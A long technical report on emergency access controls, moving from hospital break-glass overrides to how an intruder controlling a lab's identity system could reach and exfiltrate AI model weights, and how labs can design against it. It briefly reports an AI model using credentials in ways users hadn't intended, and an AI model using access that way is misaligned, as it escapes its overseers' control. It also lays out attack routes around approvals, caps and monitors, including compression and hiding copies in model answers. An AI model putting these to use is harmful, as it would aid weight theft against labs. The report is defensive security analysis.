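Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined a hospital's access logs and found that staff used the override too often for it to count as an exception. Many of the reasons they gave were uninformative or came from a ready-made list. The log was also too large to audit for misuse. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, which appears to describe the same study, reports that staff had used the override to open about half of 100,000 patient records,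 and that roughly 45% of the system's users had used it.

Reviewing a sample doesn't solve the problem at that scale. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian student thesis, simulated auditing at a large hospital and found that checking even a few percent of the entries would be a very large job.

Australia's national health record system has a much lower rate of emergency access, but the reviews there are weak too. The national audit office, ANAO, found that monthly uses of emergency access rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, about 0.1% of all access to the system. The patient had set a restriction to override in only 8.2% of these cases. The agency running the system asked for an explanation each time, but some healthcare providers never replied. Other replies suggested a possible breach of the law, and the agency had not passed any of these cases to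 the privacy regulator.

By 2022, staff were using the function 6,557 times a year, or about 546 times a month. OAIC's *Handling of personal information* (2024), a report by that regulator, surveyed clinics and pharmacies that had all used it during the year:

- 65% of those that answered the question said they had not used it.
- Only 28% of respondents said they made a record of each use.
- Fewer than 13% reviewed the system's access logs.
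- 89 respondents had a written policy on keeping records of emergency access, but almost half of these kept no such records.

The percentages cover only organisations known to use the function, many of them small, so they don't apply to healthcare as a whole. But they show that a written policy is poor evidence of what people do. An assessor reviewing an emergency account should ask for the record of its last use and compare it with the sign-in log.

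Frequent use makes misuse hard to find because the log contains many legitimate entries that look much like improper ones. Suppose ten of the 6,557 uses were improper and a reviewer checked a random 5%. The reviewer would have only a 40% chance of checking any of the ten, and might not recognise it as improper.

Better analysis can help where heavy use is unavoidable. *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* (Stark, Gewald and colleagues, 2018) sorted more than 60,000 accesses at a university medical centre into plausible and questionable ones, so its data protection officer no longer had to rely on random samples. Another approach is to limit what the override reveals. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (Muslim and Grégoire, 2026) proposes emergency access that opens only the parts of a record relevant to the patient's condition, but tests it only in simulation.

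Hospital figures can't predict how often administrators will misuse an emergency account, because doctors face urgent cases every day, while a company may go years without a lockout. But administrators, like doctors, will be tempted to use the account when the normal route is merely slow. CSA-in-a-Box forbids this and tells anyone who forgot to request a role through PIM to file a ticket and wait. If the same people keep needing the emergency account, the company should fix the normal route. Rostad and Edsberg similarly used the few informative reasons in their log to work out how staff could get the access they needed without an override.

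## How control of a lab's identity system can lead to its model weights

An intruder with the Global Administrator role still needs a way to reach the model weights, because the role governs Entra, while a lab that uses Azure keeps its weights in storage with separate permissions. The intruder has to gain access to that storage, or pose as a researcher who already has it, and then get a very large file out of the lab's network. The lab can stop the theft at any of these steps, but only with a control that a Global Administrator can't switch off.

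### The route from administrator to weights

Suppose a lab keeps encrypted weights in an Azure storage account and the decryption key in a key vault. A cluster of servers loads and decrypts the weights to run the model. Researchers and administrators sign in to everything through Entra.

| Step | What the intruder does | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Take over the Azure subscriptions | Claims the right to assign Azure roles, then assigns some to an account of their own | Keeping the weights where the tenant's administrators have no authority |
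| Open the storage | Lists the storage account's access keys, or changes its network settings to let their own computer in | Disabling access keys, and a network barrier that Azure administrators can't change |
| Get the decryption key | Gives their account permission to use the key vault | Holding the key outside the tenant, under quorum approval |
| Use the cluster | Runs a program with the same rights as the one that serves the model | Running only software that a separate team has reviewed and signed |
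| Pose as a researcher | Resets the researcher's credentials, or registers an extra sign-in method | Approval by a colleague whose identity the lab checks without Entra |
| Send the copy out | Uploads the weights to a server elsewhere | A cap on outgoing data that no cloud administrator can raise |

Once intruders control the subscriptions, they can attack the storage, the key vault or the cluster. Microsoft advises against standing access to subscriptions. Following that advice gives defenders a signal to detect, but it may not slow an intruder much, since a single request was enough in the Sysdig case.

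Encrypting the weights gives limited protection, because the cluster has to decrypt them to use them. An intruder who can run a program on the cluster with the model server's permissions may get a decrypted copy without accessing the key vault.

An intruder posing as a researcher can reach the weights even if they are in another company's cloud, as long as that cloud accepts Entra sign-ins. Resetting the researcher's password might alert them, because their old password would stop working. Adding a passkey is less likely to be noticed, because the researcher can still sign in as usual and may never check the list of registered methods.

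Requiring a second employee to approve access doesn't necessarily prevent this. Someone who controls the identity system can request the weights as one researcher and approve the request as another, and the log will look like a normal approval involving two people. The approval system has to recognise people by something Entra's administrators can't reissue, such as hardware keys it registered itself.

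### How Storm-2949 reached secrets, storage and servers

Storm-2949, the intruder who emptied a key vault in the earlier case, followed much of this route. Microsoft described the intrusion in May 2026 and said Storm-2949 wanted as much sensitive data as possible from the target organisation. Microsoft doesn't name the organisation or describe it as an AI lab, and doesn't link the group to a government. Its account doesn't mention the Global Administrator role, and Storm-2949 started with employees who already had powerful Azure roles. The intrusion is therefore evidence about the later steps, while Storm-0501's attack showed a Global Administrator taking control of subscriptions.

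Storm-2949 took over several accounts, apparently by starting self-service password resets for chosen employees and persuading them to approve the resulting MFA prompts. Microsoft suggests that the intruder might have called, posing as IT support, and said the account needed urgent verification. Storm-2949 then set new passwords, removed the employees' sign-in methods and registered its own phone. The targets included IT staff and senior leaders.

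From then on, the intruder could pass for an administrator by using real employees' accounts and Azure's own management tools:

- **Files.** The intruder downloaded files from OneDrive and SharePoint, in one case thousands in a single action. They repeated this with every compromised account, probably because each could open different folders. They were particularly interested in documents about remote access.
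- **Secrets.** The secrets from the key vault included database connection details and, Microsoft believes, the credentials for the organisation's main web application. The intruder signed in to the application, changed its password and copied its data.
- **Storage.** They changed the network settings of several storage accounts to admit their own addresses, obtained the access keys and downloaded large volumes of data over several days.
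- **Database.** They changed the firewall rules to let themselves in, signed in with stolen credentials and later deleted the new rules.
- **Virtual machines.** They created a local administrator account on one machine. On several, they tried to disable antivirus protection and installed a remote-control program, which they tried to disguise as part of Windows. They also took certificate files that might contain private keys.

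The intruder created the local administrator account with VMAccess, an Azure tool for restoring access to a machine when its administrators have lost their credentials. VMAccess is a form of emergency access, though many organisations may not think of it that way. If a lab keeps its Entra emergency keys in a safe but lets every subscription administrator use VMAccess, it has left another emergency route open.

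Narrow permissions stopped Storm-2949's first attempt on the key vault and its attempt to add a credential to an application's identity. Repeated attempts to reach the main web application directly also failed, probably because of network restrictions. The intruder eventually got in because one employee's account had too much power over the vault.

Microsoft recommends private network connections to storage and vaults, tighter limits on who can use VMAccess, and policies that enforce these settings. These measures would have hindered Storm-2949. They are weaker against someone who starts as a Global Administrator, because that person can obtain the right to change both the settings and the policies.

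### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) describes the company's research systems in unusual detail. They ran on Azure, with Entra as the "identity foundation". An internal service called AccessManager handled access requests. Access to storage containing model weights required approval from more than one person and expired after a set time. The storage had private network connections, and the research environment could send data only to approved internet destinations.

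The post doesn't say whether a Global Administrator could bypass AccessManager by granting the same access directly in Azure. An assessor would need to know this, because an approval system checks only the requests that go through it.

That description is now more than two years old. An undated job advertisement, OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, says the identity team protects weights and other systems "across multiple cloud environments", so OpenAI may no longer rely on Azure alone. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger isolation for research workloads and fewer standing privileges. OpenAI designed the new network controls so that one compromised workload can't by itself provide access to the internet or other internal networks. The announcement doesn't say who can access the weights.

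Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published more about weight security. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) still lists an October 2024 plan to remove permanent, high-privilege access to weights. By May 2025, Anthropic had introduced "two-party control" as part of its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to protect models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anyone who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically.

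Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten controls, including two-party approval, whose description is partly redacted. The table shows how someone who controlled the identity system might try to get around the most relevant controls the two labs have described. Whether any attempt would work depends on details neither lab has published.

| Control | Described by | What the intruder might try |
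|---|---|---|
| Approval by another person | OpenAI and Anthropic | Posing as everyone involved |
| Access that expires | OpenAI and Anthropic | Requesting it again |
| Signing in again every hour | Anthropic | Using a credential they registered themselves |
| Approved devices only | Anthropic | Getting a device approved, or taking over an approved one |
| Approved network locations only | Anthropic | Working from a compromised machine inside the network |
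| Approved internet destinations only | OpenAI | Changing the list, or misusing a service that is on it |
| A cap on outgoing data | Anthropic | Raising the cap, or copying slowly |

Fake weights could catch an intruder who gets past these controls, because someone posing as a researcher might not know which files are real. Anthropic's 2024 plan included fake weights as bait, and the company reported in 2025 that it uses deception technology such as honeypots (decoy systems or files that nobody has a legitimate reason to open).

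### How much a cap on outgoing data helps

A cap on outgoing data takes advantage of the size of the weights, which according to Anthropic can be several terabytes. The time needed to copy them is:

time = file size in bits ÷ transfer rate in bits per second

The table shows how long it takes to copy a model of 2 terabytes (16 trillion bits), and how much of it an intruder would copy out in 90 minutes, which is how long a slow response to an emergency-account alarm might take.

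| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy the whole model | Share copied in 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | All of it |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 34% |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 3.4% |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 0.3% |

A lower cap gives the lab time to react, but a state intruder who can stay for months can wait 18 days, so the lab also has to notice the transfer. An intruder could shorten the transfer by rounding each of the model's numbers from 16 bits to 4. This would cut the file to a quarter of its size, though the copy would probably perform somewhat worse.

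The cap also has to keep working when an intruder controls the identity system. Storm-2949 changed the network settings that blocked it, and an intruder could do the same to a cap that exists only as a cloud setting. Anthropic called its own caps "preliminary" in 2025 and said it expected to reach limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult.

A cap does little to protect algorithmic secrets, meaning the methods a lab uses to train its models. These may fit in a few documents or code files, which an intruder could send out in seconds. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, has extended its earlier work on protecting weights to cover these secrets.

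### State intruders and the published standards

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections aren't meant to stop the intruder who matters most here. Its February report excludes from their scope nation-state attackers capable of novel attacks and "sophisticated insiders", defined as employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. The company's next report apparently keeps the exclusion. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of that report, says it lists ten controls, with the caveats on six redacted. Anthropic reportedly says that no frontier AI developer, itself included, can yet protect its weights against such attackers.

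Some critics doubt that Anthropic meets even the lower standard. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* disputes the company's claim that it is protected against most attackers who try to steal its weights.

Labs and critics often measure weight security on the five-level scale from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the attackers that a lab should be able to withstand. The last column is an inference from those descriptions, not RAND's list of requirements.

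| Level | Attackers | What this implies for privileged access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic sign-in protection |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Phishing-resistant sign-in for every administrator |
| 3 | Organised criminals and insiders | No single employee can reach the weights, including an administrator |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state groups | Weights stay protected even if an intruder controls the identity system |
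| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | Weights stay protected even if several administrators and their computers are compromised |

An ordinary emergency account could undermine a lab's claim to level 3. If one person can open the safe, sign in and reach the weights, the lab isn't protected against that insider, however strict its everyday approvals are.

According to the summary of an older talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, most labs were at level 2 or 3, and reaching level 5 could take five years of research and development. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that weights are sometimes still on researchers' laptops, although the speaker expects this to become less common. An intruder who controlled device management could reach those copies without accessing Azure.

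According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy names RAND's level 4 and recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the CEO. Anthropic also wrote that it could not commit to following such recommendations unilaterally. If a lab did follow the recommendation on insiders, its CEO could declare an emergency but couldn't use it to get the weights.

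Anthropic is also working on isolated networks, which would make control of the ordinary identity system much less useful to an intruder. In May, it doubted that they were feasible within one or two years. By October, Anthropic (2026) had built a prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". The project had mostly tested how much isolation reduces productivity and had not focused on physical security.

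Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists a possible pilot in which all staff, including those who train models, would work through an interface instead of with the raw weights. An intruder posing as a researcher would then no longer get a file to copy. Anthropic chose to start with two other projects.

Neither lab explains what happens to these controls in an emergency. OpenAI's 2024 and August 2026 posts don't mention emergency accounts, and neither do the security section of Anthropic's 2025 report, the weight-security appendix of its February 2026 report or its October roadmap. The labs may have plans they haven't published, since they have good reason not to reveal where they keep such credentials.

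Both labs acknowledge exceptions. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that research sometimes made them vital, with other controls to compensate. In 2025, Anthropic said it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses". An assessor should ask whether the list of exceptions includes every emergency route, and whether any of them avoids two-party approval.

### Which emergencies require someone to read the weights

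A lab could justify emergency access to weights if some plausible emergency required a person to read them. The usual candidates don't:

| Emergency | What has to happen | Does a person need to read the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity outage or lockout | Someone corrects the faulty policy or signs in another way | No |
| Lost encryption key | Someone restores a backup of the key | No, but anyone who sees the key may be able to decrypt a copy |
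| Failed serving cluster | Someone rebuilds the servers, which then load the weights automatically | No |
| Suspected theft | Someone cuts connections, ends sessions, saves the logs and replaces credentials | No |
| Suspected tampering | A program checks the weights against a recorded fingerprint, and someone restores a clean copy | No |
| Shutting down a model | Someone stops the servers and prevents them from restarting | No |
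| Loss of a data centre or cloud provider | Someone has an encrypted copy moved elsewhere | No, but someone has to authorise a complete copy |

Shutting down a model is probably the most urgent of these. OpenAI's August announcement describes a monitoring system that alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. At the pace of the invented lockout described earlier, fetching a key and PIN from a safe would take more than half of that time. The people on duty therefore need a way to stop a model without opening the safe, and the lab can give them one because stopping a model doesn't reveal its weights.

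In April 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that let them use several Claude models, including one that was not generally available. They had access to that model for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had accessed the weights.

A program can check a model's weights for tampering by calculating a fingerprint, a short value that changes if any of the weights change. A person can't learn much by reading the weights, which are billions of numbers. Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights.

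Researchers who urgently want to examine weights, for example when a training run goes wrong, can use the ordinary approval process. If that process is down, the lab can pause the run until approvals work again. Pausing may be expensive, but it is better than giving everyone a reason to use the emergency route.

AI agents on a lab's internal computers are another reason to keep emergency credentials off the network. Anthropic reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 very occasionally used credentials in ways the user hadn't intended.

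Losing an encryption key or a data centre is harder to handle safely. Someone who restores the key to the key vault doesn't need to see the weights, but could decrypt them if they kept a copy of the key and obtained the encrypted file. If a data centre is lost, moving the weights to another provider creates a complete second copy, and a dishonest administrator could choose where it goes. In both cases an intruder could use the emergency as an excuse for what would otherwise look like theft, and a state intruder might cause the outage for that purpose.

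## Designing emergency access to systems that hold model weights

Hardly any emergency requires a person to read model weights, so a lab can let its emergency staff stop, isolate, repair and re-key systems without letting them copy a model. But access built for repairs may also let someone reach the weights, and it is a hidden backdoor if they can do so without the approval or knowledge of the people who protect the weights.

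### Seven tests for a hidden backdoor

An assessor can apply seven tests to every emergency route. The table applies them to an ordinary, well-run Global Administrator emergency account. Different people hold its key and PIN, and the company runs a drill every 90 days.

| Test | Evidence to ask for | Result for the emergency account |
|---|---|---|
| Is the route in a written inventory? | The inventory, compared with the permissions actually in force | Passes, if the inventory also lists the other routes this account can open |
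| Does it allow only listed actions? | A failed attempt at something not on the list | Fails, because the role can change almost everything |
| Does it take more than one person? | A failed attempt by one custodian alone | Passes at the safe, but one operator controls the session afterwards |
| Can someone who can't use it see every use? | An alert that reached a person outside the administration team | Passes only with logs and an alarm outside the tenant |
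| Does the access end by itself? | A permission that has expired | Fails, because the role is permanent |
| Has anyone tested it recently? | The record of the last drill, matched with the sign-in log | Passes |
| Can the lab remove it completely? | A trial removal, then a failed attempt to get in | Partly, because deleting the account doesn't undo access it has given to others |

The account fails two of the tests however carefully the company stores the key. That is tolerable for a tenant that runs email, since the account exists to repair faults nobody predicted, but not for model weights. The lab has to make sure that the account can't be used to reach the weights.

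The inventory and visibility tests show whether a route is hidden, while most of the others show how much damage it could do. A route doesn't become a backdoor just because it's untested, but staff who don't trust the official route may keep a spare that they never write down.

The inventory is probably the hardest test to pass, because many emergency routes don't look like accounts. They include VMAccess, the Azure repair tool that Storm-2949 misused, as well as the right to restore a backup to a new machine, a cloud provider's support staff, and the authority to approve software. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar examines an AI service that runs inside protected hardware and describes another route. Someone might have added a login key that gave full control of the protected environment, and an assessor who relied only on the service's cryptographic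 proof of its software couldn't have told whether anyone had.

### Four designs for the same emergency

A lab can choose among four designs:

| Design | Best case | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| No human access, even in an outage | An intruder with every administrator's credentials finds no way to log in | Staff can't diagnose a fault that their tools don't cover |
| Restore-only access | Staff bring the service back without seeing the weights or the key | Somebody approves malicious software, which then reads the weights |
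| Reading the weights with quorum approval | Several people stop an improper request | The reader leaves with a copy, or the approvers collude |
| A sealed all-powerful account | It can repair almost anything, including faults nobody foresaw | One theft exposes everything the account can reach |

The designs can coexist. A lab could reasonably keep a sealed account for its office tenant and allow only restoration where the weights are.

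### No human access at Apple and AWS

Private Cloud Compute is the system Apple uses to run AI models too large for its customers' phones and computers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that cloud service administrators can usually get highly privileged access during an outage, and that it is very hard to limit what they do with it. An administrator who backs up a live server in a hurry might accidentally copy users' data, and criminals try to steal administrators' credentials to get the same access.

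Apple built servers without debugging tools, general-purpose logging, or remote shells, which let an administrator type commands on a distant machine. Only measurements Apple specified in advance can leave a server. Each server runs only software Apple has signed, and nobody can add more while the server is running. Apple promised to publish every production version, and a user's device sends data to a server only after verifying that it is running a published one.

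Apple has since extended the system to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the rule against privileged access still applies there. Apple alone approves the software, and it keeps a tamper-evident ledger of the hardware. For the most sensitive components, it relies on proofs from at least two independent vendors.

This system protects users' data from Apple's staff. It is weaker evidence that a similar design could protect a model from the company that owns it, because Apple's software signers could presumably approve a program that copies a model. That would be risky, since the program would be published and outside researchers might find it. A lab that won't publish its software would need an outside auditor who can inspect it as thoroughly as those researchers could.

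Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses a similar design, called the Nitro System, for the servers it rents to customers. AWS says that nobody can log in to these machines or read a customer's memory, and that maintenance staff can use only a limited set of logged commands. It acknowledges that these restrictions sometimes prevent its engineers from investigating a subtle fault on the affected machine, so they have to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate test hardware.

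The security company NCC Group reviewed this design at AWS's request. Redford and Kuan (2023) report in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* that the design prohibits emergency procedures for bypassing security, and that they found no gap that would undermine AWS's claims. Two details would be useful to a lab. Operators' temporary passes last long enough to cover an interruption of the service that issues them, but expire soon enough to limit misuse. Quotas restrict how many machines one operator can affect, so AWS expects a malicious operator to do about as much harm as a small hardware failure.

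AWS later wrote that third parties like NCC Group had "independently validated" its approach. That fairly describes the design review, but Redford and Kuan worked mainly from interviews and AWS's documents and did no practical testing. Their scope excluded firmware, physical security and the software that separates customers from one another.

Nitro keeps Amazon's staff out of a lab's machines, but not the lab's own administrators. To keep administrators out too, AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* recommends building a machine image that doesn't allow interactive login, runs only trusted software, and has a firewall and storage that nobody can alter. Staff then manage the machine through logged commands.

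A lab could run a finished model this way fairly easily, because it can discard a faulty machine and start another. Training is harder because a fault that appears only after weeks on thousands of processors may be impossible to reproduce on a small test system, so researchers will want to inspect the real one.

### Google's approvals and its exception for lockouts

Google allows emergency access to its production systems, but an engineer normally has to request temporary membership of a role, give a business reason and get another authorised person's approval. The membership typically lasts less than a day. As of June 2024, Google said that nobody could access its most critical services alone, even in an emergency, except to recover from a lockout. A security team reviews every grant of access to those services afterwards.

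Most engineers don't get a shell even then. They send commands through a proxy, a program that carries out a fixed set of actions for them. It runs harmless commands immediately but requires a second person to approve risky ones, such as deleting files. An intruder with one engineer's account could run only the harmless commands.

Google has spent years removing direct access, but it still keeps something close to a sealed account. In a lockout, one person may open a shell without approval. Google creates the keys for this in a separate, auditable process, stores them offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and records the complete session.

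In the chapter *Design for Least Privilege*, Google engineers Barrett, Joyner and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many session-recording tools, and that even a full transcript can be hard to audit. Besides the usual monitoring and testing, they recommend that emergency overrides for network access work only from "panic rooms", which have extra physical security.

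Google normally blocks programs that nobody has reviewed, but *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a separate emergency override that lets a developer run one. The developer must give a justification, and the system saves a reference to the code and notifies the central security team and the service's owners. A daily check looks for programs that still break the rules. *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* describes a similar override for Google's cloud customers that logs every use.

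That is sensible for a web service, where a quick repair may matter more than preventing every bad program. On a machine that holds decrypted weights, it would be a backdoor, because an unreviewed program could read the weights and send them out before anyone responded to the notification. A lab that copies Google's practice should keep the second approver but leave out the software flag wherever weights are in memory.

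### How restore-only access works

Restore-only access depends on giving the decryption key to a machine instead of a person. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a reference design, which works roughly like this:

1. When a model is ready, a program encrypts the weights with a data key. A key service then encrypts the data key with a master key, which stays inside tamper-resistant hardware. The lab can keep both encrypted files in ordinary cloud storage.
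2. A machine starts a protected environment, often called an enclave, whose memory is closed even to the machine's own operating system. The hardware takes fingerprints of the software as it loads.
3. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a report containing the fingerprints and the public key.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the approved software.
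5. If they match, the service decrypts the data key and encrypts it again with the enclave's public key. Only that enclave has the private key that can open it.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights in its protected memory and starts running the model.

NVIDIA describes the same sequence for companies that run someone else's model on their own machines.

When a machine fails, the operator starts another approved one, which goes through steps 2 to 6. The key service encrypts the data key for the new machine, so the operator never sees or exports the key. If the lab suspects that the data key has leaked, a program inside an enclave can decrypt the weights and encrypt them with a new key. This protects future copies, but a thief who already has the old key and an old encrypted file can still decrypt that file.

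Losing the hardware that holds the master key is more serious. Microsoft lets customers of its managed hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices for keys, rebuild a lost module in another region. They need the latest full backup, a file called the security domain, and enough of the private keys that protect that file to meet a quorum. Rebuilding restores the master key inside new hardware, so again nobody has to see it. The lab must check that the new module enforces the old release rules. Otherwise, the people who rebuilt it might be able to give themselves the data key.

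According to Microsoft, permission to manage one of these modules as an Azure resource doesn't include permission to use its keys. An intruder who has taken over the lab's Azure subscriptions might be able to delete the module, but couldn't decrypt anything with it unless they also obtained a role inside it.

For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's two highest security levels as requiring a master key that exists only inside an enclave. This makes recovery harder because some current enclaves have no permanent storage, and a key service in one of these must run continuously and keep the key in memory. A power failure that stopped every copy of the service could destroy the key. A lab would therefore need several copies at separate sites, each configured to pass the key only to another approved enclave.

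Current AI processors aren't quite ready for this either. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, notes that memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell processors depends partly on the host computer's main processor. The manufacturers' security claims also exclude physical attacks, and an intruder might combine permitted operations to leak data. Labs have to press manufacturers for better protection years before they need it, because new hardware takes that long to develop.

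### Who could still take the weights

The hardware checks which software is running, but not whether that software is malicious. Whoever approves the software can therefore approve a program that steals the weights.

| Who | What they could do | What would make it harder |
|---|---|---|
| People who sign approved software | Approve a program that sends out the decrypted weights | Outside review, and a quorum for each signature |
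| People who edit the key-release rules | Add a rule that gives them the data key | Rules that cloud administrators can't change |
| People who control the build system | Insert malicious code after the review | Two teams building the program separately and comparing the results |
| Someone who kept an old approved version | Run it and exploit a flaw that the lab has since fixed | Removing retired versions from the approved list |
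| Someone who can start an enclave in debugging mode | Watch the program while it handles the weights | Refusing keys to enclaves in that mode |
| Someone with physical access to a machine | Attack the hardware directly | Tamper protection, and a rule that nobody enters alone |

Editing the rules may be the easiest of these. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an intruder who takes over a lab's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, changes one policy and decrypts them. A lab can avoid this by running its own key service outside the cloud account, but building one securely is difficult, and a mistake in how it checks the machines' reports could cause it to accept a false report.

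Software signers face particular pressure in an emergency. If the approved software itself has a fault, someone will want to sign a quick fix that nobody has had time to review. The lab should keep an older version that it has tested, still considers safe and can return to at once. It can also keep the key service disconnected whenever no machine needs a key, an option that Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for especially risky models. An intruder who has prepared a malicious program then also has to wait for the service to come online, or cause an outage that brings it online.

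### Reading the weights with quorum approval

Researchers may have a good reason to examine weights, for instance after suspected tampering. Requiring a quorum to approve access makes this safer but doesn't change what happens after approval. If the researcher gets a file containing the weights, the protection ends as soon as the file is on their computer.

The draft SL5 standard avoids this by keeping the work inside the protected environment. It prohibits interactive programming there, so researchers must submit each program for testing and signing before it runs. Two people must also authorise any operation on weights, and at least one of them must be a custodian whom the lab has vetted to its highest level. Under these rules, a lab could let a researcher run an approved analysis and take away the result, which might be a few pages of numbers instead of a terabyte of data.

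*The Data Enclave Advantage* (Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson, 2025), a white paper by two employees and an adviser of a data security company, proposes emergency accounts with no permanent permissions. The holder can use such an account only to ask several people for access that soon expires. This design would pass the expiry test that a Global Administrator account fails, but it wouldn't work during an outage of the request system, so it suits access that can wait. As support, the white paper claims that the intruders in the Midnight Blizzard breach used an emergency account, but Microsoft described an old test account and never said it was for emergencies.

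Approvers have the same weaknesses as the custodians of a safe. A manager may pressure them to agree, and an intruder may compromise several at once if they share a computer system. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the requester confirm the most dangerous operations on a separately secured phone and that a colleague also approve them.

### A complete design for an invented lab

Suppose a lab keeps its only model, which is 1 terabyte, in a weight store with machines at two sites. The lab's office tenant runs on Entra and has two ordinary emergency accounts. The weight store doesn't accept Entra sign-ins. People sign in with hardware keys that the store's own staff registered in person, so an intruder who becomes Global Administrator can read the company's email but can't sign in to the weight store as someone else.

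Five custodians control the store's emergency powers. They work in different departments, one is employed by an outside auditor, and none of them administers the office tenant. Different actions need different levels of agreement:

| Emergency action | Who must agree | Wait | Could it expose the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or isolate machines | One person on duty | None | No |
| Rebuild machines with software already approved | Two people on duty | None | Only if that software is malicious or flawed |
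| Restore the master key to new hardware | 3 of 5 custodians | None | Only if the new hardware has weaker release rules |
| Approve new software or change the release rules | 3 of 5 custodians, plus a matching second build for software | 24 hours | Yes |
| Analyse the weights inside the store | 3 of 5 custodians | 72 hours | Yes |
| Raise the cap on outgoing data | Nobody, as an emergency action | Not applicable | Yes |

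Restoring the master key has no waiting period because the service may be down until the key is restored. To make this safe, the replacement hardware accepts only the old release rules, which take another day to change.

The 72-hour delay begins once the approval system has notified all five custodians and the outside monitoring company. Any one custodian can cancel the request during that time. A compromised custodian could therefore block research, but the lab can tolerate this because analysing weights is rarely urgent. The clock has to run inside the tamper-resistant hardware, because otherwise an intruder with an administrator's account could shorten the delay by changing the system time.

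Suppose a fire destroys the first site at 02:00, including the hardware that holds the master key. A duty engineer isolates whatever is still running there. Three custodians drive to the second site with their recovery keys and restore the master key from backup at 04:10. The replacement machines report what software they are running, receive the data key and load the model. The model is answering requests again by 04:40, without anyone having seen the key or the weights.

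This works only because the second site already has an encrypted copy. Sending one under the cap would take nearly a day. The draft SL5 standard has the same problem and requires labs to carry larger transfers on encrypted physical media. A lab that plans for this never needs to raise the cap in an emergency.

The route for stopping or isolating machines needs only one person, so it fails the test that requires more than one, but it can't expose the weights. Every route that could expose them needs at least two people and can pass all seven tests, though the lab has to keep showing that it does. The lab can rehearse the analysis route with a worthless file in place of the model, and let each approval expire after four hours. When a custodian leaves, the lab cancels that person's hardware key and creates a new set of recovery keys. The old recovery keys may still open old backups, so the lab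 must destroy those backups too, or the departing custodian's share will still count toward the quorum needed to open them.

### What the data cap achieves, and how an emergency could undo it

The cap in this design is 100 megabits per second for everything leaving the weight store. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 100,000,000 bits per second = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

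If the duty team answers an alarm and cuts the connection within 20 minutes, the intruder has time to copy 15 gigabytes, or 1.5% of the model, which is unlikely to be of much use alone.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains why it is attractive to limit how much data can leave a data centre. If only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. Most other controls stop particular methods, and an intruder may use one that the lab hasn't considered.

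Now suppose that the emergency account can change the cap, perhaps because somebody worried about moving data quickly after a disaster. An intruder who steals the emergency credentials would raise it before copying anything:

| Cap after the change | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Share copied in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second (unchanged) | 22 hours | 1.5% |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 15% |
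| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | All of it |
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | All of it |

At 10 gigabits per second, the intruder has copied the whole model seven minutes before anyone cuts the connection. The team responds as fast as before, but the change to one setting has made a small loss total. The draft SL5 standard therefore calls for a physical limit that works even if other security measures fail. In the invented lab, the only cable out of each site runs through equipment that can't transmit faster than the cap. Raising the cap requires installing different equipment with two people present.

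The 1.5% depends on three assumptions, and a careful intruder would try to make all of them false. One is the file's size. If the intruder first compresses the model to a quarter of its size, the full copy takes 5.6 hours and the share lost in 20 minutes rises to 6%. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) still counts upload limits among the simplest and most effective defences. It also suggests limiting transfers between machines inside the data centre, which would slow an intruder who wants to assemble the file somewhere less protected.

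The calculation also assumes that the alarm goes off when copying starts. An intruder who used only a tenth of the cap might hide the copying among the model's ordinary answers and finish in a little over nine days. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends checking that every message leaving a server matches a request that came in. This would expose a plain upload, but not weights disguised as answers to an accomplice's questions. A daily limit on the total data leaving the server would help with both.

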